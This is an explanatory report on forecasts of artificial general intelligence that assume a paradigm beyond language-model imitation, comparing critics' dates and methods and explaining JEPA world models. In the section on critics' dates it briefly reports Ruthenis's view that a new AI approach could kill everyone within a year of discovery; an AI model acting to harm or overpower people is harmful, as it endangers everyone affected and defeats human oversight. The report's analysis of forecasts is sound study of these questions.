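# AGI forecasts that assume a new paradigm beyond language-model imitation

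## What is being forecast, and what is the condition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do, without human help, essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Many forecasts of its arrival start from language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and project their recent progress forward. Some researchers reject that starting point, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning. They hold that a system that gets its abilities from imitating human text will not become AGI at any size, and that AI first needs a different basic method, or paradigm. The condition in this report is that AGI needs a paradigm that is either undiscovered or unproven. Some people who accept the condition still expect AGI fairly soon.

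Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a test that an AGI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He doubts that language models will ever pass it. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sees little left to do on the same systems. Wang thinks the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer intelligence. The work he calls plumbing may include much of what Byrnes means by general intelligence.

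### How developers train a language model

The first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a neural network to predict text. Developers collect a large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Engineers score it by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. This is the average of −log p over text not used in training, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next token.

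Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this stage as the source of nearly everything else. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the later techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that prediction has already produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's own figures, which put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. If the logarithm is the usual natural one, a score of 0.99 means the network is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 means about 2.1. These differences are small for such large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which ability would appear at which score.

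A freshly pretrained language model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To make the model helpful, developers add a stage of human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly.

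The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests, and makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning as it goes. The training algorithm makes the successful approaches more likely, without anyone having to show the model a solution.

The balance between these stages has shifted over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, although they are almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. If he is right, the critics' description "it only imitates text" was fair for a 2022 model but is much less accurate for its successors.

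### Imitation, experience and world models

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. In learning from experience, the system acts, observes the consequences and adjusts. A world model is a learned internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions.

A system could learn to drive by imitation, studying thousands of hours of recordings and copying how good drivers turn the wheel and press the pedals in each situation. It would do well on roads like those in the recordings. But good drivers seldom drift onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto the road. A system that learns from experience can turn too sharply, detect the car lurching and turn less sharply next time, without a demonstration. A system with a good world model can foresee that braking late on ice will cause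 a slide, so it brakes early without having to skid first.

LeCun favours building such a model with a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of missing or future input, rather than the pixels or words themselves. In the driver's case, it is meant to capture that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb and ignore the exact pattern of the leaves behind her.

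Sutton's plan for an intelligent agent, which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, has four parts. A policy selects actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component works out the agent's present situation, and a transition model predicts what each action would lead to. The agent keeps learning throughout its life. He argued that a language model learns from examples of what a person did in a given situation, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

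Patel disagreed, and called language models the best world models anyone has built. The Decoder quotes Pachocki as saying that pretraining builds a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality. The two camps partly mean different things by the term. A network trained on a million accounts of skidding cars may well hold a usable map of how cars skid. Sutton also wants the system to test its model against the results of its own actions and revise it when those results differ from its predictions.

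Language models rarely do that once they are in use. The Mint column *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that developers freeze a model's weights at release, so nothing a user shows it afterwards changes them. The model can still use new information within a conversation, which Patel considers a real form of adaptation.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks complicates the contrast, since it is already a kind of learning from experience. Patel based his main objection on this. He argued that a model must get some answers right before there is anything to reward, that imitation gets it to that point, and that learning from experience could then be added. Sutton gave two replies. The first was that mathematics is a special case, because one can calculate the consequences of an assumption, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have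 to be learned by acting. The second was that AI methods that started from human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that learned for themselves and could use more computation. The second reply is the weaker one, because Patel agrees that most future computation will go into experience and disputes only where to begin.

Byrnes also argues that imitation yields impressive abilities quickly, then levels off at existing human knowledge. He compares the paradigm he expects to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Such a system starts from nothing, so it is useless for a long time, but once it matches a skilled human it needs little further work to go well beyond. If a new paradigm would develop this way, the lack of any visible rival to language models today is weak evidence of how near one is.

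The language models in question are those of late 2026, and the chatbots of 2023 are a poor guide to them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the help of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* described independent checks as still running, and three days later Raj still called the proof a claim under scrutiny. Google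 DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says that models increasingly help to develop their successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. In pretraining, OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. Reliability lags behind. In mid-November the best score on a test of factual recall that tracks hallucinations was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

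### Three sizes of paradigm change

A paradigm is a basic method of building AI systems that a whole field refines and scales. Researchers disagree about how large a change must be to count as a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks what the most recent common ancestor of language models and AGI will be if AGI is not a language model. People have given three answers.

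The smallest change adds a component to existing language models. The usual candidate is continual learning, which would let a model keep adjusting its weights after release. The Mint column describes one early version, developed in 2025 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which language models wrote their own training notes and updated their weights from them. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set then solved over 70% of them. Solving puzzles is far short of learning a job, but the method did not replace the language model. Developers also change the design of their models in other ways. According to Mint's *Caution*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning without writing it out in human language. Few people would call that a new paradigm, though it changes how the model reasons.

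A larger change would replace both the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and the practice of starting from human text. AGI would still use deep learning, meaning a many-layered neural network that learns from data. Alexander places LeCun in this category. The category is loose because the transformer is an architecture and text prediction is a training goal, so a research programme can drop either and keep the other.

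The largest change would replace deep learning or reduce it to one part of something else. Alexander attributes a view of this kind to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with other methods. Byrnes's view is harder to classify because he expects a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex. Nobody yet understands that algorithm, so nobody can say how much of today's deep learning it would keep.

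The forecast date depends heavily on how big a change counts as a new paradigm. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years will, at the median, last another *a* years. He applies it to the time since the last breakthrough of each size and gets nine more years for a change as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. He gives no figure for an added component, but if the step-by-step reasoning of 2024 counts as the last change of that size, the same arithmetic gives two years.

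| Size of change | What would survive | Last change of similar size | Median wait, counted from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added component | The language model | Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 years (2028) |
| Replacement for the transformer | Deep learning | Transformer, 2017 | 9 years (2035) |
| Replacement for deep learning | Perhaps neural networks | Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years (2042) |

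The rule is crude, and the individual dates deserve little weight. They are also dates for an idea, not for AGI. But the dates in the top and bottom rows are fourteen years apart only because the two rows use different definitions of "new paradigm".

A survey that asked whether AGI needs continual learning would record agreement between people with opposite plans for it. The Mint column treats continual learning as an add-on, while Sutton sees it as a reason to start again. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

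### Conditional and overall forecasts

"If AGI needs a new paradigm, it will come around 2040" is a conditional forecast. It does not tell anyone when to expect AGI, because it leaves out how likely the "if" is. An overall forecast has to weigh both possibilities:

P(AGI by *t*) = P(current methods suffice) × P(AGI by *t*, given that they suffice) + P(condition) × P(AGI by *t*, given the condition)

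Here *t* is any year, and the probabilities of the two cases add up to one. Byrnes assigns nearly all his probability to the condition, though he grants that he could be wrong, so his conditional and overall forecasts are almost the same. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes the opposite view, as the title of Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* indicates, so the second half of the formula hardly affects his forecast. Forecasters who give substantial weight to both cases need all four numbers.

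Even if current language-model methods suffice for AGI, they may need decades of scaling and repair to reach it, and another approach could get there first.

The probability of the condition and the expected wait also depend on how large a change counts as a new paradigm. Someone who counts continual learning should think the condition fairly probable and the wait fairly short, while someone who counts only a successor to deep learning should think it less probable and the wait longer. Both can arrive at the same overall forecast. It is a mistake to combine the high probability from the broad meaning with the late date from the narrow one, because that makes AGI look further off than either meaning supports.

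Given the condition, the time until AGI has two parts. Discovery time runs from now until the key idea of the new paradigm exists and someone has shown that it works on a small scale. The development lag runs from that demonstration to AGI. For the transformer, Alexander counts five years from invention to ChatGPT, which was a successful product but not AGI. Byrnes also separates the two parts, but he starts the second one later. His estimate of zero to two years begins just before the new paradigm starts to seem relevant to AGI, and he says that most of the work is in getting to that point. Some of that work would fall within the development lag as defined here, so his estimate covers only part of the lag.

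The two parts combine as follows, with *d* standing for each possible year of discovery:

P(AGI by *t*, given the condition) = the sum over *d* of P(discovery in year *d*) × P(lag is at most *t* − *d* years, given discovery in *d*)

Adding the median discovery time to the median lag does not, in general, give the median date of AGI. The lag may also depend on when the discovery comes. Alexander argues that most of the transformer's five years went into scaling up, and that if a new paradigm were discovered in 2030, the computers would already be built.

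The two halves of the main formula are also not independent, since language models that fall short of AGI might still help find what replaces them. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", Free Press Journal reports. On his view, progress in language models shortens the discovery time even if the condition is true. Byrnes expects language models to help the search only in the way that programming libraries and search engines do.

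Forecasters estimate the discovery time and the development lag either from a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, or from researchers' plans. The following sections give estimates for each part of the forecast, starting with the critics' own dates.

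## What dates do the critics give, and how do they reach them?

Most critics who name a date expect AGI somewhere between 2030 and 2050. One puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Seven have said enough about timing to compare: Byrnes; Marcus; Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who now runs Safe Superintelligence; Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher; François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles; and Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

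| Forecaster | Missing ingredient | Forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | About 2030 (reported) | AGI | By March 2026 |
| Ruthenis | Agency that stays on course through long, unfamiliar tasks | 5–15 years (2030–2040) | AGI from a different approach | March 2025 |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalisation | 5–20 years (2030–2045) | A system that learns as well as a person | November 2025 |
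| Byrnes | A learning algorithm like the cortex's | "Probably 5 to 25 years" (2030–2050) | The next paradigm, with superintelligence close behind | June 2025 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, computer use, more intelligence | About a decade (2035) | Agents that can do an employee's or intern's job | October 2025 |
| Bouchard | Fast, efficient learning | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 | AGI that learns as efficiently as people do | October 2025 |
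| Marcus | Symbolic methods joined to neural networks | No year | – | September 2026 |

These forecasts are for different events. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he does not know when the next paradigm will arrive, then argues about when superintelligence will. He can treat the two questions together because he expects superintelligence at most two years after the paradigm first looks relevant. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expects the new approach to kill everyone within a year of its discovery unless something prevents it. Both ranges already include development time, so adding several years of development would count that time twice.

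Karpathy's estimate of a decade is the one most often quoted as a date for AGI, partly because of the title of Patel's interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In the interview, he is estimating when employers would use an agent in place of an employee or an intern. An intern cannot do all the intellectual work that people can, so Karpathy's date for AGI that can do all of it should be later than 2035.

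Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would take 5 to 20 years to reach a system that can learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Such a system would still have to learn particular jobs. He expects companies to use a lot of computation to make one learner excellent at litigation, for example, and another at something else.

### Experience and intuition

Patel asked Karpathy why he expected a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching people in AI make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He said the remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

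Karpathy did not list those predictions or their outcomes, so nobody can repeat the averaging, but he described two failures that seem to have shaped his estimate. Around 2013, much of the field turned to agents that learned to play Atari games, which he now considers a misstep. Later, at OpenAI, he worked on Universe, a project that tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. He concluded that researchers kept trying to build complete agents too early, before language models could give them the understanding they needed.

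OpenAI released Universe in 2016. By the time of the interview nine years later, developers were training agents for the same job on top of language models. Karpathy thought these agents were much more competent but still missing some parts. The nine-year gap fits his estimate of a decade well, but it is a single case, and he did not offer it as a measurement.

Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite intuition. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he wrote that many of the gaps looked quick to solve if people put in the work, and that a decade "seems like an eternity". He did not derive a date either. Both men follow the field closely and had seen the same products, so they disagree mostly about how long known problems take to fix, and neither tried to measure this.

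Sutskever explained his forecast even less. When Patel asked him for one, he said "I think like 5 to 20" years. He was clearer about why he expects a wait. He thinks that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", because nobody knows how to make AI systems generalise as reliably as people do. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. The first age of research lasted about eight years, which is within his forecast range, but he did not connect the two.

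Sutskever also has a stake in the answer. His company exists to test his ideas about generalisation, and he said it had made good progress over the previous year, so he may know something outsiders do not. He also had a reason not to say that the company's goal was fifty years away, because it had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion.

### Comparisons with earlier AI progress

Byrnes is the only one of the seven who argues separately for each end of his range. To readers who think 5 years is too short, he points out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning as a whole was a backwater as recently as 2012, thirteen years before he wrote. He adds that the next paradigm could move faster, since the builders of GPT-4 had to wait for huge data centres and a large pool of trained experts, both of which now exist.

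The five years to GPT-4 began when the first GPT model already existed, so they include development time but not discovery time. For Byrnes's paradigm to produce superintelligence by 2030, someone would have to find the key idea almost immediately or already have published it in some obscure paper. The comparison supports his modest claim that nobody can rule out 2030, but it gives little reason to think 2030 is likely.

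For readers who think 25 years is too long, Byrnes argues instead that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time even when many able people want them. In one of his examples, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a framework that looks elegant in hindsight. Another example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. If the proof claimed in November 2026 holds up, the problem will have stayed open for 167 years, as his argument requires. But a language model will also have helped to solve it, which makes the example more awkward for Byrnes because he expects language models to be only ordinary research tools in the search for a new paradigm.

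Byrnes's lower figure of five years also comes partly from intuition. He doubts that anyone will succeed sooner, "just based on my own inside view" of where researchers are and how fast they have been moving. He bases his upper figure on the general difficulty of finding ideas. He says he does not spend much time on the question because he would want urgent preparation whether superintelligence were 5 or 25 years away.

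### Lists of missing abilities

Another way to reach a date is to list what today's systems lack and estimate how long each item will take. Ruthenis does this briefly. He argues that language models handle problems close to those in their training data but go wrong when a task grows more complex than the patterns they have memorised. He expects none of the known improvements to fix this. He judges that few "qualitative insights" remain to be found, and guesses 5 to 15 years.

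He doesn't say how many insights are needed or how long each would take. AlexNet, the network that helped start the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012, followed by the transformer five years later in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning seven years after that in 2024. If that pace continued, his range would leave room for one or two more changes of that kind. But he allows that the missing piece may be either a slight change to the design of language models or a completely new approach.

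Marcus's list is older and more explicit. His 2020 article, *The Next Decade in AI*, set out four goals. The first was to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables as ordinary computer programs do. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) describes his view that language models will not reach AGI without such methods, and that the large AI companies have quietly begun to use them. In a post on X circulating by June 2026, Marcus claimed that the field had come a long way towards the first goal in three years. He wrote that if it had followed all four of his suggestions from the start, "we might actually have reached AGI by now."

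That timetable, in which a serious effort might have completed the whole programme in the six years from 2020 to 2026, is surprisingly short for one of the field's best-known sceptics. With the first goal now well advanced, an equally serious effort beginning in 2026 should finish by about 2032. If each of the three remaining goals instead takes three years, the pace Marcus describes for the first, the programme ends in 2029 if teams pursue them at the same time, and in 2035 if they pursue them one after another. Marcus makes none of these calculations and names no year for AGI, but he does reject early dates. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) recounts offering to bet Musk a million dollars after Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

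Chollet has similarly claimed that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the whole industry followed it into language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeats this old remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet has since reportedly shortened his forecast from about ten years to about five, and an episode of the podcast Lightcone (2026) on his work includes a segment titled "AGI by 2030?". Subtracting the setback from 2030 would put AGI between 2020 and 2025 in a world without OpenAI, which is hard to believe, so the remark makes more sense as a complaint about research priorities than as part of a forecast.

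The main weakness of the list method is that two people with nearly the same list can reach different dates. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, is not one of the critics, but in April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Karpathy's list also includes continual learning and remembering what a user has told the system. Karpathy expects solving the problems on his list to take until about 2035, while Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

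Hassabis's date has moved even though his list has changed little. Tom's Guide reports that he gave five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years in October. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact sequence is uncertain. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take AI seriously. Still, his December 2025 range ran from 2030 to 2035 and reached Karpathy's date. Over the next ten months, the main change was in his impression of how fast researchers were solving the items on his list, helped by the progress of AI agents.

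### What a range like 5 to 25 years means

Ruthenis writes that he does not know the timings, and Byrnes adds that nobody else does either. A wide range is a reasonable way to express that uncertainty, but it is a probability interval only if the forecaster says how likely the event is to fall inside it. Ruthenis, Byrnes and Sutskever do not give that probability. Byrnes's "probably" could mean 60% or 90%.

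Since the probability is missing, we can assume that each man means an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the event comes before the range begins and a 10% chance that it comes after the range ends. The median then depends on how the probability is spread within the range. An even spread makes every year in the range equally likely. A proportional spread (a lognormal distribution) makes the event as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double it, which suits quantities that could be off by some multiple.

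| Forecast | Median, even spread | Median, proportional spread | Chance by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, 5–15 years | 2035 | 2033 | 30–40% |
| Sutskever, 5–20 years | 2038 | 2035 | 20–25% |
| Byrnes, 5–25 years | 2040 | 2036 | 20–25% |

On the proportional reading, the three medians lie within three years of each other, although the upper ends of the ranges are ten years apart. The choice of spread alone moves Byrnes's median by about four years. The differences between the forecasters are therefore small compared with the uncertainty inside each forecast, and quoting only the upper ends of the ranges exaggerates them. All three ranges also start at exactly five years, which suggests that the forecasters were using a round number for "not soon" more than making separate estimates.

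In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) puts the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, and compares it to the chance of the Green Party's candidate winning the American presidency. In a follow-up three weeks later, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) repeats the number for AGI by the end of 2032. On the assumptions above, Byrnes and Sutskever give AGI by that date at least 200 times the probability.

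Bouchard mainly argues that general intelligence requires quick, efficient learning, that current systems learn very slowly, and that larger versions will have the same fault. Bouchard says a new paradigm will come eventually, but thinks that even if somebody discovered it soon, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working AGI in seven years. Byrnes disputes this last point.

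These are reasons to expect a late date, but they aren't enough to justify an estimate below 0.1%. One of Bouchard's supporting points is that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. Suppose someone read the other quarter as a 25% chance that current methods suffice. For the total to stay below 0.1%, the chance of those methods reaching AGI by 2032, if they do suffice, would have to be below 0.4%. Bouchard would reject the 25%, but then the survey gives little support to the forecast.

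Bouchard also reports being over 95% confident in the estimate, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it is wrong. If the right figure in that case were only 5%, a 5% chance of error would add 0.25 percentage points to the forecast, more than twice the limit. Someone with that much doubt about the argument should give a higher number.

Part of the gap comes from how Bouchard defines AGI. The system must need no more examples than a person to learn something, be at least as reliable, and be equally good at new problems and new ideas. A system that did all the intellectual work people do, but needed a thousand times as much practice, would fail this test and pass most others. Such a strict definition should make the forecast date later, perhaps by many years. But it does not explain the factor of 200 between Bouchard's forecast and Sutskever's, because Sutskever is also forecasting a system that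 learns as well as a person.

### Why a shared diagnosis leads to different dates

Chollet and Bouchard disagree about the date more sharply than any other pair in the table, though they have almost the same complaint about language models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation, and that tests should measure how efficiently a system infers rules, explores unfamiliar surroundings and learns new skills. Bouchard recommends Chollet's criticism of language models. If Chollet's reported date is a median, he thinks AGI by 2030 is about as likely as not, while Bouchard thinks it is almost impossible even by 2032.

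Even a correct account of what current systems cannot do does not show how long the fix will take, so it cannot settle which critic's date is right. Chollet thinks the field is already changing direction. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expects it to move towards systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions, much as human programmers do. Bouchard counts the time to AGI from a new idea that nobody has had yet.

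How much existing technology a forecaster expects to keep also matters. Karpathy wants to keep the language model. He compared such models to ghosts that imitate people, and doubted that a single algorithm could learn everything from scratch, since even a newborn zebra inherits much of what it needs from evolution. His ten-year forecast therefore allows time for many fixes to language models and perhaps some research, but it does not require a successor to them. Under the narrower meanings of "new paradigm", he does not accept that one is needed. Byrnes would discard language models and start again with a different learning algorithm, yet he allows for a date as early as 2030 because he thinks the algorithm, once understood, will need very little further development or computing power.

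Critics who think AGI requires a large change from current methods do not always give late dates. Byrnes expects a difficult discovery followed by a very short period of development, while Karpathy expects an easier discovery followed by years of engineering. If they swapped their assumptions about development time, Byrnes's forecast would be much later and Karpathy's would be much shorter than a decade.

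### What could prove these forecasts wrong

AGI in 2028 would fall outside Byrnes's 80% interval. If a language model reached it, that would refute his assumption that AGI needs a new paradigm, but it wouldn't test his estimate of how long a new paradigm will take. If a new brain-like system reached it, that would count against the estimate, though a single miss would be weak evidence against Byrnes as a forecaster, since an 80% interval should miss one time in five. AGI can't miss the interval by arriving too late until 2050.

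Few observations before then would help test Byrnes's forecast. He expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive until late, which would fit either no visible progress in 2029 or a few scattered, obscure papers. His range of "probably 5 to 25 years" does have a fixed starting point, June 2025, and he left it unchanged when he added a note on algorithmic progress elsewhere in the essay in July 2026. By the end of 2026, about 3.5 to 23.5 years of it will remain. A critic who repeated the same range every year without a starting date would never be wrong. Marcus makes this complaint about Musk, who in April 2024 expected AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 and in August 2026 gave the end of 2027 for a similar claim.

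Sutskever's prediction that current methods will peter out is also hard to check. Patel asked whether stalling would mean the companies earned no more than the low hundreds of billions. Sutskever replied that they might make "stupendous revenue" even while stalled. Commercial success therefore would not show him wrong, and he offered no other measure.

Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. This tells readers which development to watch for, although "solved" is vague enough that he could dispute whether it had happened.

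Chollet committed himself to a clearer sign, based on his organisation's test ARC-AGI-3. The test puts an AI system into small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the best models scored below 1% in the spring of 2026, and that Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

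This was real progress by Chollet's standard, and it fits a date near 2030 better than one near 2050. However, the games are small, and Astra learned through notes and stored reasoning. Success at them does not show that a model can keep learning a job for months, the ability Karpathy and Hassabis both think is missing.

The result is harder to interpret as evidence about the condition. Astra seemed to do what language models supposedly could not, and ARC Prize found that it turned each environment into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He may be right that the ingredient he asked for has begun to appear. If so, it appeared in the kind of product he had criticised, without a separate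 research programme to discover it. If critics count every success of a language model as the arrival of the missing ingredient, they can maintain the condition indefinitely, but it no longer supports a late date.

A better test of Marcus's scepticism about short timelines is the bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, on whether AI would manage a set of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could do some of the tasks, but only exceptional people could do others, such as writing work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. The bet will have a clear result in little more than a year, but it won't show when he expects AGI.

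Bouchard's forecast will be the easiest to judge. If AGI arrives by the end of 2032, the evidence would favour a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance over Bouchard by at least 250 to 1. If it does not, the evidence would favour Bouchard by only about 1.3 to 1, because the other forecaster also thought AGI would probably not arrive by then.

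## What timetable do joint-embedding world-model programmes claim, and how far have they got?

LeCun made his clearest forecast in early 2025, when he expected a new AI paradigm within three to five years, or between early 2028 and early 2030. This forecast covers only the paradigm, and human-level AI could come much later. His candidate is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). By late 2026, researchers had used JEPAs to plan simple movements of real robot arms. In one test, an arm succeeded in 70% of its attempts to pick up an object and put it in the position shown in a single picture.

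### How a JEPA learns

Suppose a robot arm works at a table with a camera above it. The training data are recordings in which each image *x* comes with the action *a* that the arm took next and the image *y* that followed. Training then repeats these steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the image *x* into a list of numbers called a representation, *E*(*x*).
2. A second encoder turns the later image *y* into a representation, *E′*(*y*).
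3. A predictor takes *E*(*x*) and the action *a* and computes a guess at the later representation, *P*(*E*(*x*), *a*).
4. The training algorithm measures the squared distance between the guess and the real thing, ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E′*(*y*)‖².
5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make that distance smaller.

The system never has to draw the later image, which LeCun considers the main advantage. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company, he says he has worked on the problem for over 15 years and was "essentially failing the first 10 years" because he tried to predict video pixel by pixel. He gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. People can predict that it will fall but not in which direction, so no system can reliably predict every pixel.

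Suppose a pen falls left or right equally often, and the representation records the direction as −1 or +1. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0, which corresponds to a pen that falls neither way. The encoder can avoid this problem by recording only that the pen fell, but it then loses information that could matter, for example if there is a full glass on the left. Some researchers have therefore built a JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes with probabilities, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), they have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

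Training can also fail more completely, in what researchers call collapse. If the encoders turn every image into the same numbers, say (0, 0), the predictor only has to output (0, 0) to get zero error, although the system has learned nothing. The driving paper *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) defines collapse as all representations converging to one constant vector.

There are two main ways to prevent collapse. I-JEPA and V-JEPA, the early versions for images and video, use what LeCun calls distillation. The second encoder is a slowly updated average of the first, and gradient descent does not adjust it directly. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses the same set-up. This works in practice, but a constant output would still have zero error, so the error itself does not rule out collapse.

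The newer way is to add a penalty. In LeJEPA, published in November 2025, Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced one called SIGReg, and the quantity to minimise becomes:

prediction error + λ × penalty for badly spread representations

The number λ sets how much the spread matters. Each image's representation is a point, and the penalty is smallest when the points from a batch of images have a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. Checking that shape directly is hard in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the points onto many different lines and checks whether they follow a bell curve on each one. If the representations collapsed, all the points on each line would sit in one place and the penalty would be large. The penalty therefore allows a single encoder to process both images, as in the robot planner of *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level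 World Models* (2026), without the slowly updated copy.

### How a JEPA plans

A trained JEPA predicts the result of an action, but a separate search procedure, the planner, chooses which action to take. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup on the shelf, and the encoder turns it into a representation. The planner generates many sequences of actions, and the predictor steps through each one, so that each prediction is the starting point for the next. The planner picks the sequence whose final predicted representation is closest to that of the goal. The robot usually carries out only the first part of the plan, then takes a new picture and plans again.

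Engineers call this model-predictive control. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) recommended it over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to correct the system when a plan's result differs from the prediction. He would also add costs for unsafe predicted states. According to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese-language report on a June 2026 interview, he accepts that such a system could still fail if a cost is badly designed or a prediction is wrong.

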